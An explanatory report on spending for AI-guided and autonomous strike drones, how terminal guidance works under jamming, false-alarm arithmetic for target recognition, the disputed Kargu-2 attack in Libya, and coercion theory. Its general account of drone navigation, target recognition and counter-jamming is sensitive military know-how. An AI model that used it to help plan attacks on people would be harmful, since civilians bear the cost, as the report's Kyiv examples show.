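Russia keeps a large part of its military budget secret, but because it is at war, outsiders have more physical evidence. They can count the drones it launches, read serial numbers and identify components in the wreckage, compare satellite images of factories, and sometimes obtain leaked contracts. To estimate spending, they multiply an estimated quantity by an estimated price. If an analyst concluded that a factory made 50,000 drones in a year at between $20,000 and $50,000 each, the total would be between $1 billion and $2.5 billion, excluding the cost of building the factory or developing the software. Many of the production figures come from Ukrainian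 intelligence, which has better access than most sources, but Ukraine is also a party to the war.

The European Union mostly lends money for weapons or co-finances them rather than buying them itself. Its largest recent scheme, SAFE, offers member states up to €150 billion in loans, mainly for joint arms purchases. The loans can pay for drones and AI, as well as ammunition, artillery, air defence and much else, but neither drones nor AI has a fixed share. Governments that borrow from SAFE may also list the purchases in their own defence budgets, so adding the €150 billion to national figures could count the same weapons twice.

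Turkey and Israel are major drone makers, but they export many of their drones, so their companies' sales figures partly measure what other countries spend.

### Private money

Anduril, the American company that makes the Altius drone, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 and another $5 billion in May 2026. The second round valued it at $61 billion, twice as much as the first, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026). Its revenue had doubled to $2.2 billion in 2025, and it had delivered its first major programme for a foreign customer, the Australian navy. The company plans to spend the new money on factories, research and other infrastructure, according to Chomsky's *Anduril raises $5 billion in Series H funding round*.

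Helsing, a Munich-based company founded in 2021, raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion. Großwald (2026) called it the largest defence-technology funding round in European history. Press reports in May had put the round at $1.2 billion, but investors wanted more shares than Helsing was offering. Many of the investors are American, as The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* pointed out, although Helsing's appeal to European governments rests partly on being European.

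Anduril can spend the money it raised, but not its $61 billion valuation, which applies the price of the new shares to the whole company. At about 28 times 2025 revenue, the valuation indicates that investors expect enormous growth. Anduril needs that growth to justify the price, so the company and its backers have a strong interest in larger military orders.

Not all of the money raised is for autonomous weapons. Anduril and Helsing also make surveillance systems and software, and some of their weapons need an operator's approval before they attack. Adding private funding to government spending would also count some costs twice. If investors pay for a factory and a government then buys drones from it, the price of the drones will usually include part of the cost of the factory.

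### Building the weapon before the order

Traditionally, a ministry buying arms writes down what it needs and pays a company to develop it, often for years. Legislators can question the project each time it appears in the budget. Companies with private money can instead guess what armies will want, build it, demonstrate it and then look for a buyer. Rheinmetall demonstrated the FV-014 to what it called a "potential NATO customer" two months before Germany signed its contract. Helsing is using part of its new funding to develop the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft that it hopes to fly in early 2027 and bring into service around 2029.

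Private funding has advantages for the public. If the aircraft fails, investors lose the money. Officials can compare competing designs and test a real weapon before they commit to buying thousands. The traditional method has a poor record. Jarvis wrote in his foreword to the British plan that 47 of the 49 major projects the government inherited were late or over budget.

The drawback is that the company makes important choices before any public body is involved. Its engineers decide how a drone recognises a tank, what it does when the radio link fails, and whether the software could attack without human approval. Legislators can still refuse to buy the weapon or ask for changes when they see it, but by then changes are no longer cheap, and soldiers may already want it badly.

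Germany's handling of its loitering munitions suggests a parliament can recover some of this control by setting conditions. The committee lowered the ceiling, kept three suppliers in competition, and required progress reports. The government can also cancel if a product fails qualification. Legislators questioned Stark's ownership because the American investor Peter Thiel held shares in it. Defence minister Boris Pistorius told reporters that Thiel's stake was below 10 per cent and gave him no access to the company's operations. Jeanne Dillschneider, a Green member of parliament, objected that the government could not explain how much influence Thiel had. The government accepted a written commitment from the company.

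These conditions mostly concern cost, ownership and whether the weapon works. A software update that let a drone attack without an operator's approval might not affect any of these. A parliament that wanted to control autonomy would have to require the ministry to seek permission again for such an update, as Germany's ministry must before it buys more drones.

Britain is trying to involve investors earlier. It has set up an advisory group from venture capital, banking and elsewhere in finance, whose job includes advising on investment priorities. It also plans to give investors more notice of what the armed forces might buy, which could keep companies from building products the forces don't need. But the advisory group gives people who may profit from particular purchases a chance to influence military priorities before Parliament has debated them.

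### Is there an arms race?

An arms race requires rivals to react to each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, expressed this in the 1930s as a pair of equations, one for each country. The first is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is a country's level of arms, y is its rival's, and the left side is how fast the country is adding arms. The number k measures how strongly it reacts to the rival, a measures how much the burden of its existing arms holds it back, and g stands for every other motive. The rival has a matching equation, with l in place of k and b in place of a. If k times l is greater than a times b, reaction outweighs restraint and both arsenals keep growing.

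Lessons from another country's war belong in g. Two countries that watch drones succeed in Ukraine will both buy drones at about the same time, even if k is zero, meaning that neither responds to the other's weapons. Rising spending in many countries is therefore weak evidence of a race. Better evidence would be a government setting its procurement targets by counting a rival's weapons, ordering more soon after the rival does, and cutting back when the rival cuts back. If governments are copying lessons instead, countries with no quarrel between them should buy similar weapons after the same battles and lose interest once those weapons stop working.

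Russia and Ukraine are reacting to each other. Khmara's goals for Ukraine in 2027 are to have more FPV drones than Russia and several times more long-range drones. But the two countries are at war and would compete to produce any useful weapon. They are also competing mainly over the number of drones, most of which people still steer.

The evidence from Britain and Germany points more towards learning from recent wars, combined with a general fear of Russia. The British plan repeatedly cites the lessons of Ukraine, and the press release justifies the spending by citing the number of drones used there and in the war with Iran. The plan does not tie its drone funding to a count of Russian drones, though Jarvis said the money would help Britain "stay ahead of our adversaries". Pistorius said Germany was drawing on Ukrainian experience, and he warned that drones might not stay dominant. The budget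 committee approved far less than the ministry had wanted, and legislators would probably have been less cautious if they had believed they were losing a race in this particular weapon.

Allies are also developing similar weapons. Britain wants to fly a demonstrator of an uncrewed combat aircraft by 2030, Helsing is building one in Germany, and Anduril has already flown one for the US Air Force. The countries may be responding to the same threats or copying each other's ideas, and the companies are competing for the same customers.

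People who talk about an AI arms race usually mean one between the United States and China, which is also the hardest case to assess. The Pentagon designed Replicator largely with the Pacific in view, which fits the idea that it is reacting to China, though Congress has so far been unwilling to fund most of the Pentagon's drone request. Showing a race would also require evidence that China adjusts its purchases in response, and nobody outside the Chinese government has reliable figures for those purchases over time. A race between the two countries is plausible, but spending data cannot establish it. For now, the evidence for an arms race is strongest for drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and much weaker for autonomous weapons worldwide.

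### What can be compared across countries

| Country | Amount | Period | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over £5 billion | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Uncrewed and autonomous systems, including unarmed ones | Plan |
| Germany | About €840 million | From 2026 | First contracts for three loitering munitions | Approved or signed; bulk purchases await qualification |
| Ukraine | 2.3 trillion hryvnias | 2027 | All weapons and military equipment | Draft budget from September |
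| European Union | Up to €150 billion | 2025 to 2030 | Loans for many kinds of arms | Lending limit |
| China and Russia | No official figure | – | – | – |

These sums would not be comparable even in dollars, because they cover different things. Britain's figure includes submarine-hunting vessels, while Germany's covers only loitering munitions, so the gap between them doesn't show that Britain spends several times as much as Germany on attack drones. Adding up the rows would be even more misleading, because they mix plans, contracts and loans.

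Prices also differ, because wages and parts cost less in some countries and an army at war may accept a crude drone that a peacetime procurement office would reject. Counting drones instead of money does not solve the problem, since a Ukrainian FPV drone that flies a few kilometres and a Virtus with a range of over 130 kilometres each count as one.

Some narrower comparisons are valid. Helsing's and Stark's first contracts are for the same amount, type of weapon and customer, so their delivery dates and test results can fairly be compared. Anduril's two funding rounds are comparable with each other and with Helsing's. A single government's spending can be tracked from year to year if its categories stay the same, but Britain's two £5 billion announcements show that they may not.

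A useful international comparison would need the number of weapons each country has received, their range and price, and whether they can attack a target that no operator selected. Governments publish the number, range or price of some weapons, but no budget cited here records whether a weapon can attack without an operator selecting the target, which is what would identify it as autonomous.

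## How does a weapon strike a distant target without an operator?

Before launch, people give the weapon a route, an area to search and a description of what to attack. Its cameras and other sensors collect the information that an operator would otherwise use, and its software steers it into an object that matches the description. Armies often automate only part of this process. Many long-range drones in Ukraine navigate by themselves for some of the flight, but a person still chooses the target. In December 2026, however, a Ukrainian official said that Russian drones over Kyiv were selecting targets with their onboard systems.

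### One attack, from planning to report

Ukraine's "middle strike" drones attack trucks, depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of them, the US-developed Hornet, is a polystyrene aircraft that has a two-metre wingspan and costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes* (2026) summarises the Ukrainian defence ministry's explanation of how AI guides such drones.

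Before launch, planning software combines intelligence on Russian air defences and jammers to find a route through gaps in radar coverage and behind high ground. The drone carries satellite images of the terrain and the location of a "target grid", the area where it will search.

An operator flies the drone at first. Satellite navigation is unreliable near the front because jammers drown out the signals or send false ones. A drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but errors build up. If the heading is wrong by one degree, the drone will be about a kilometre off course after 60 kilometres. To correct this, software compares the roads, rivers and contours in the camera's view with stored satellite images and works out where the drone is.

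When the drone reaches the target grid, its onboard software takes over. The software searches the video for shapes it learned from pictures of military equipment, and checks surface texture and heat to tell real vehicles from decoys. When it finds a match, it marks the object, tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone into a dive.

Designers have to decide in advance how close the match must be and what the drone does if nothing matches, the software loses track of the object, or the drone reaches the edge of its area. Israel's Harpy, for example, can return to circling if the radar it is homing in on switches off.

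The drone can send back video of its approach only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the army needs another drone or a satellite to find out what the drone hit.

In its account, the ministry does not say whether an operator must confirm the target after the software marks it. If an operator must, the drone is only semi-autonomous. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, says these drones home in "semi-autonomously".

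Ukraine's Lyutyi drone has a much longer range and has hit oil refineries deep inside Russia. One of its operators described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers the war up to early 2025, reports that such drones usually follow more than 1,000 waypoints and navigate partly by themselves. Before a mission, the operator receives a minute-by-minute attack plan of 15 to 20 pages. People still flew most of the Lyutyi's final approach by hand, but Ukrainian officials would not explain how they kept the link to the drone open.

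### Why jamming moves the last human decision earlier

Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can block a radio link, and transmissions can reveal where a drone or its operator is. Video can also arrive late. Ukrainian pilots told CSIS of delays of two or three seconds, in which time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

Jamming makes all of this worse. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut a drone's link within 200 to 300 metres, just before it hits. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and long-range drones leaving Ukraine must cross a 60-kilometre-wide strip of them along the border. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

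Final-approach guidance lets a drone attack through the jamming. The pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch, then the software tracks the truck and flies the drone into it. The attack is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the truck. Recognition software typically works from about a kilometre away in combat, well outside the range of a portable jammer. A Hornet diving at 200 kilometres an hour would cover that kilometre in 18 seconds and spend only the last five or so inside the jammed zone.

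For those 18 seconds, the drone can continue its attack despite the jammer, but the pilot can no longer call it off, even if a bus pulls up beside the truck. The gap between the last human decision and the strike is much longer if the software also chooses the target. That decision might then be the launch, and a drone cruising at 120 kilometres an hour takes 50 minutes to fly 100 kilometres.

Armies can also keep the operator's link to the drone and protect it from jamming. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that he expected more drones to use fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has put cameras and mesh radios on long-range drones. In a mesh network, each drone can relay signals for the others, so the operator's link has several possible paths.

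Better navigation also helps weapons cope with jamming, at least against fixed targets. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reported that researchers attributed the bombs' improved accuracy to modernised satellite navigation. Laichter's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found a device for navigating by the Earth's magnetic field in the wreckage of a Russian Geran drone. A weapon flying to fixed coordinates does not need software to choose its target. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to adopt autonomous targeting, mainly against moving targets, but does not force them to.

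Jamming can also leave the software to make worse decisions. On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Ukrainian jammers had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). He said that when Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones, lose their link, they normally search for a target until they run out of fuel, but that this time Russia had used a different program and the drones were attacking more or less at random. The drones damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy.

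A drone killed at least four people at a Kyiv shopping centre the next day, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. The newspaper's sources warned that a jammed drone might attack any building in the city.

Beskrestnov's explanation is plausible, but he speaks for one side, and a deliberate attack on central Kyiv could cause similar damage. The claim that Russia has the technology has some support. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using computers that cost about $100. If Beskrestnov is right, the jammers protected the Russian operators' intended targets but left the drones to crash into something else in a crowded city.

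### How much does final guidance improve hit rates?

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures mostly concern semi-autonomous guidance.

These rates are best read as rough estimates. CSIS took them from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and drone companies, several of which agreed on the numbers, and did not measure them itself. The companies sell the guidance modules and the military was trying to get more of them, so both had reason to be optimistic. CSIS also wrote that strikes became "three to four times" more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10 to 70 per cent is sevenfold.

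These hit rates do fit another CSIS finding, that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance, which is a little over eight drones at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

The guidance helps beginners most, and they can learn to use it in less than a day. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so it would roughly double their success rate rather than multiply it by seven. A "success" may mean only that the drone hit a tank somewhere, not that it destroyed the tank.

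Accounts differ on how well the guidance works. Bohdan's unit tested AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Makers of such systems told CSIS that theirs could hit vehicles moving at 64 or even 80 kilometres an hour. Both could be right, since a truck is much easier to follow on a smooth road than across a rough field.

The technology has also spread since CSIS did its interviews. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. According to Trench Art, a website that covers the war, large-scale use of AI targeting began on small quadcopters in 2025 and on middle-strike drones in 2026, and the jamming problem is largely solved. Analysts counted 130 middle-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to RSIS, but without a count of the drones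 that missed, this does not give a hit rate.

A convincing test would compare similar pilots flying drones with and without guidance against similar targets, and would count every launch. Armies at war have little time for this, and failures are harder to count than hits because a drone that crashes out of contact leaves no video.

### One operator, many drones

Flying many drones at once does not by itself make a swarm. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. People controlled the machines remotely, so the operation kept soldiers out of danger but still needed many operators.

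For one person to direct many drones, software has to do most of the flying and searching. The person's attention then becomes the bottleneck. If 20 drones each find a possible target within two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each target, including the time to switch between videos. The operator could let some targets go, approve the whole batch or leave the choice to the software.

In a swarm, the drones also coordinate among themselves. They could exchange their positions and remaining fuel, and the software could assign each target to the drone best placed to attack it. If one drone crashed, another would replace it without an order from the ground. A central computer could assign the targets instead, but it would need links to all the drones, which an enemy could jam.

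This makes a swarm harder to stop and harder to predict. The commander may know the area and the type of target without knowing which drone will attack which vehicle, or in what order. Errors can also spread. If one drone reports a school bus as an armoured vehicle, the software might send three others to attack it. A well-designed swarm could instead use the other drones to check the report from different angles, though this would take some time and a lot of communication.

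In early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments in Ukraine and no true swarms, in which drones communicate and adjust their actions together. Claims about swarms had exceeded this for years. By 2020, the Turkish manufacturer STM was describing its Kargu-2 drone as suitable for swarms of up to 20. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that progress since then has been quick enough for President Volodymyr Zelenskyy to warn that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

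### How an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a drone flies over 10,000 vehicles and other objects, of which 100 are military targets. Its software detects 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. In this invented example, the software flags 95 targets and 198 other objects, so a detector that sounds accurate can be dangerous.

The software correctly flags 95 of the 100 targets. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, which is 198 false alarms. Of its 293 alarms, only 95, or about 32 per cent, are real targets. In general, if p is the share of objects that are targets, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

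share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

False alarms outnumber real ones here because there are 99 other objects for every target. An operator who checks each alarm has a lot of work and 198 chances to make a mistake. If the drone dives at the first object it flags, it has about a 68 per cent chance of attacking the wrong one.

Commanders can improve these odds by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and when. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that people set all three limits in advance for the loitering munitions that could already choose their own targets. The table applies such limits to the same example.

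| Limit | Targets | Other objects | Targets flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Area: a zone with few civilians | 100 | 900 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| Time: curfew hours, with 80% fewer other objects | 100 | 1,980 | 95 | About 40 | 71% |
| Type: only close matches to a tank | 100 | 9,900 | 70 | About 20 | 78% |
| Area and type together | 100 | 900 | 70 | About 2 | 97% |

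The area and time limits reduce the number of civilian objects the drone passes, which gives it fewer chances to make a mistake without any improvement in the software. The type limit requires a closer match. In this example, that reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent, but the drone misses 30 targets instead of five. An army that badly wants to stop an advance may not accept so many misses.

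The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, argues that using such a drone only where civilians are unlikely to be present almost entirely avoids the problem of telling them from fighters. The calculation supports this as long as the area really is empty of civilians. As the article acknowledges, this restriction would not help the software recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender.

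The odds can also change after launch. If enough tanks leave the search area that only one object in 1,000 is still a target, fewer than 5 per cent of alarms will be real, even though the software is as accurate as before. If all the tanks leave, every alarm will be false.

A second sensor can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a heat sensor confirms 90 per cent of the real targets and rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 32 to about 81 per cent. But a civilian lorry with a hot engine could fool both sensors, so the gain would probably be smaller. For the same reason, drones in a swarm that all run the same software might all select the same wrong target.

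Manufacturers often advertise range and precision, which don't reveal the false-alarm rate. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software locks on from a kilometre away and hits within about 90 centimetres. A drone can be that precise and still hit the wrong truck. ZIR's software recognises civilian cars and minivans as separate categories, which should help, but a buyer would need to know how often it confuses them with military vehicles.

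### Did an autonomous drone attack people in Libya?

The most famous alleged attack by an autonomous weapon took place in Libya in 2020. The Government of National Accord, which held Tripoli, was driving back Khalifa Haftar's forces with Turkish help. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down his supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

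The panel did not describe a particular death that a Kargu-2 caused while operating alone, though many news reports took its account to mean that a robot had killed someone on its own for the first time. The panel's use of "or" also leaves unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. The panel gave sources for several nearby claims but did not footnote the sentence about programming. It listed Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya as a breach of the arms embargo, which is a separate question from how anyone used the weapon.

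Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied the autonomous attack. Ismail Demir, Turkey's procurement chief, said that the armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The EurAsian Times, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that STM's chief executive said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. Both men had an interest in protecting Turkey's reputation and drone exports. They also described the weapon's intended use, which may differ from its actual use in Libya.

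According to the Lieber Institute, a Kargu-2 can operate autonomously or under manual control, so the dispute is partly about which mode the drones were in. Observers on the ground could not have seen that. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that autonomous drones look just like other drones. Even a close inspection of the hardware might not establish the mode.

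Government forces probably used Kargu-2 drones, which may have been able to attack without a data link to an operator. Records of the drones' settings and missions could show whether they did, but the panel published none.

A more recent opinion article, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), goes further than the UN panel did. It states that on 6 July a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. This claim faces the same problem of proof, because investigators must show both that the link failed and what the software did afterwards.

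### Decoys, weather and old maps

Russian units have begun painting some of their vehicles with zebra-like stripes so that they look less like the vehicles in targeting software's training images, according to Euromaidan Press. This suggests that Russian crews take AI targeting seriously, but it doesn't show that the stripes work. Ukrainian companies respond by retraining their models on new footage. Until they do, a model that recognised nearly every truck in March may do much worse in June.

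Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition deteriorated rapidly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. Software has improved greatly since 2017, but CSIS still listed fog, snow, darkness and dense cities as problems in 2025. Navigation can also become less reliable, because snow can hide the roads that the drone's software uses as landmarks, and shelling can flatten the buildings in its stored images.

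Even with perfect recognition, some errors would remain, because the use of a vehicle or building can change while the weapon is on its way. An operator with a working link might cancel the attack, but only if someone noticed the change and told the operator in time.

Tests can miss these problems. The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and performed badly against Russian jammers in 2022. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 trips to Ukraine while developing the X2's successor.

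Shield AI, another American company, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once. The V-BAT then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets hit. This was a much better test, but mainly of navigation and communications, because the V-BAT did not have to decide whether to attack anything.

Target selection is harder to test realistically, because the test requires civilians, decoys and an enemy trying to deceive the software. A test range can only partly imitate these, which gives an unscrupulous army a reason to experiment in combat. Kryzhanivska reported that the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin believes Russia is already doing this in Kyiv. He counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones in daylight attacks over 48 hours in December 2026, and argued that Russia was using them to calibrate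 its guidance software and studying residents' online videos to see what the drones had hit.

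## Why do militaries want to strike from far away?

Militaries strike from a distance to keep their own people alive, hit targets they could not otherwise reach, fight with fewer soldiers and exhaust the enemy's defences. Governments also hope that an opponent will give in if they can keep hitting it while losing little themselves. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already do most of this, and none of it requires a weapon that selects its own targets. Autonomy matters mainly where soldiers are scarce or jamming cuts the link to an operator.

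### Safety and reach

American pilots flew drones over Afghanistan from an air force base in Nevada, as the political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) pointed out in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, cite 568 US drone strikes from 2002 to 2015, none of which involved a pilot casualty. The US mostly used these remotely piloted drones against armed groups that had little to shoot them down with. Many drone pilots in Ukraine work a few kilometres from the front, where the enemy can trace their radio signals and shell them, though they are still safer than they would be in a trench.

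A crewed aircraft has to return, so it can use only half its range on the way out. If the enemy shoots it down, other people may have to risk their lives to rescue the crew. A one-way drone or cruise missile can use all its fuel to reach its target, which helps Ukraine hit refineries more than 1,000 kilometres away with fairly simple aircraft.

Long-range weapons also let ships and crewed aircraft stay outside the enemy's defences. Sterbenz and Trager connect this to American interest in autonomous weapons. In 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a "Third Offset Strategy", which aimed to use such technology to counter the missiles and air defences that rivals were building to keep US forces away.

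Removing the pilot does not make an aircraft hard to hit. The Predator and the Reaper, the best-known American armed drones, are slow and easy to see on radar. To get through strong defences, a drone has to be fast or stealthy, fly very low, or attack alongside many others.

### Fewer soldiers

Keeping one American service member in Afghanistan for a year cost an estimated $2.1 million in 2014, according to figures Zegart cites. In a long war, an army may not find enough recruits at any price.

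Remotely piloted drones still require many people. In Ukraine, researchers counted three to six people per small attack drone. At that rate, an army with 100 drones in the air at once needs 300 to 600 people. If software let one person oversee 20 drones, five people could oversee all 100, though the army would still need others to launch, repair and supply them. An army short of soldiers therefore has a reason to want autonomy, whatever the range of its weapons.

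In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) conclude from official statements and research projects that militaries intend to take human soldiers out of direct combat. So far, this describes what militaries plan more accurately than what they do.

### What a mass attack costs each side

Suppose an attacker launches 100 drones that cost $35,000 each, and the defenders shoot down 90 of them, using one $4 million interceptor per drone. The attacker spends $3.5 million, or $350,000 for each of the ten drones that get through. The defenders spend $360 million, or about $103 for every dollar the attacker spent.

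Both prices are illustrative and roughly match what commentators quote for a Shahed-type drone and a Patriot missile, though estimates vary widely. The table shows that, for the same attack, the result depends mostly on the price of the interceptor.

| Price of one interceptor | Cost of 90 interceptors | Defence spending per dollar of attack |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $360 million | $103 |
| $1 million | $90 million | $26 |
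| $100,000 | $9 million | $2.57 |
| $38,900 | $3.5 million | $1 |
| $5,000 | $450,000 | $0.13 |

If defenders shoot down a share s of the drones, with interceptors priced at I and drones at D, they spend sI/D dollars for each dollar the attacker spends. The two sides spend the same when an interceptor costs D/s, which is about $38,900 here. Firing two interceptors at each drone to be safe doubles the defenders' costs. This is the economic case for small interceptor drones and lasers, both of which Britain is funding.

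Larger attacks also have an advantage that the table leaves out. Suppose the defenders have only enough launchers, crews and missiles to stop 90 drones in one night. An attack by 100 drones then produces 10 hits, and an attack by 200 produces 110. Doubling the attack produces 11 times as many hits and cuts the cost per hit from $350,000 to about $64,000. These drones can fly to fixed coordinates, so an army does not need autonomous weapons to overwhelm a defence.

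Ignoring what the defenders saved makes the exchange look worse for them than it is. If each of the 90 drones would have done $5 million of damage, the defenders spent $360 million to prevent $450 million in damage. If each would have done $1 million, they lost money but may still have saved lives. The attacker may also achieve little with ten small warheads. A Tomahawk cruise missile, at about $7.5 million in the Pentagon's latest request, costs over 20 times the attacker's cost per arriving drone in the example, but it carries a much larger warhead.

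Some drones are expensive. A Reaper cost about $12 million in 2014, by Zegart's figures, so a defender who shoots one down with a $4 million missile spends about a third of what the attacker loses.

### Hurting and forcing

Militaries can use force to destroy a target or to make an opponent fear what will come next. The standard account of the second use is *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of American economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

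Schelling distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. An army uses brute force when it seizes a hill or sinks an invasion fleet, which takes enough strength but not the enemy's agreement. Hurting people gains nothing directly. It works only if the victim changes its behaviour to avoid more pain, so Schelling treats it as a vicious form of bargaining.

That bargain works only if the attacker knows what the victim values. The victim must understand what the attacker wants, be able to do it, and believe that the pain will stop if it complies. Complying must also be less bad for the victim than the pain. If the bombs will fall either way, the victim has no reason to give in. The power to hurt therefore works best while the attacker is still holding some of it back, just as a kidnapper needs to keep the hostage alive to bargain for a ransom.

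Schelling called this use of threats coercion and divided it into deterrence, which aims to prevent an act, and compellence, which aims to make someone act or stop acting. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), a guide for military officers and officials, explains why compellence is harder. A government that did not attack can say it never meant to, but one that withdraws its troops under threat has visibly given way. A demand also needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can wait indefinitely, but too short a deadline makes compliance impossible.

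Both deterrence and compellence can rely on punishment or denial. Punishment means harming, or threatening to harm, something the opponent values, such as its cities or oil income. Denial means stopping the opponent from achieving its military aim, or convincing it that it will fail. "Distant punishment" describes punishment from beyond the opponent's reach and is not the name of an official doctrine.

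### One weapon, two purposes

By Schelling's account, the attacker's purpose separates coercion from brute force as often as the choice of weapon does. The same Ukrainian drone strike on a Russian refinery could be denial or punishment. The fire may leave army trucks short of diesel, which is denial. It may also reduce the state's income and make motorists queue for petrol, which is punishment if the purpose is to make Moscow end the war.

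Air campaigns often aim both to compel a government to act and to weaken its forces. By Biddle's account, the US-led coalition bombed Iraq in January 1991 largely to compel it to leave Kuwait, and bombed Kuwait mainly to weaken the Iraqi forces there. Some of the strikes on Iraq also weakened its army by damaging the command system.

Schelling's example of prisons suggests that denial and punishment can be told apart by what counts as success. Prisons meant to keep criminals off the streets succeed by locking up a lot of them, while prisons meant to frighten people out of crime succeed when they have few inmates. Similarly, a denial campaign succeeds by destroying many missile launchers, while a punishment campaign succeeds when the opponent changes course and the strikes can stop.

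By this test, many strikes that leaders call punishment are denial or revenge. A government may say it hit an ammunition depot to punish an enemy for an attack, when the depot was worth hitting anyway. Such a strike is not punishment if the government has made no demand and would keep striking whatever the enemy did.

The answer can also depend on whom one asks. Schelling noted that Germany bombed London in 1940 to terrify its people, but Churchill saw the bombs mainly as a cause of inefficiency, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. A drone circling over a trench may similarly coerce the soldiers into surrendering, while their general simply loses a position.

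Software that selects targets can make it harder to tell what a strike is meant to communicate. If the drones that hit Kyiv on 2 December really were attacking almost at random, nobody in the city could tell from the damage what Russia wanted or how to avoid further strikes.

### Can a cheap threat be convincing?

Governments sometimes bluff, so a threat needs something to make it believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling uses the classic example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy then has to decide whether to attack soldiers who cannot retreat and have no choice but to fight.

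American troops in West Germany did something similar during the Cold War. There were too few of them to defeat a Soviet invasion, but their deaths would have drawn the United States into the war. Theorists call such moves costly signals. A government that is only bluffing will not want to make them, so an opponent can take them as evidence that the threat is serious.

Drones fit this theory poorly because they put so little at risk. *Cheap Threats* (Chamberlain, 2016) argues that airpower, drones and small deployments have made war so easy for the United States to wage that its threats no longer show it is willing to endure a long one. Small states therefore gamble, often unwisely, that the United States will give up before it achieves its goals.

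Zegart reaches the opposite conclusion. Sending an army shows that a government is willing to start a fight, but not that it will continue once its soldiers start dying. A government that sends drones loses few lives and little political support, and spends comparatively little money, so it can keep sending them. That makes a threat such as "I can send drones at you, all day long" believable. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes two further advantages from her later research. Precise weapons make punishment more certain, and the target suffers far more than the side making the threat.

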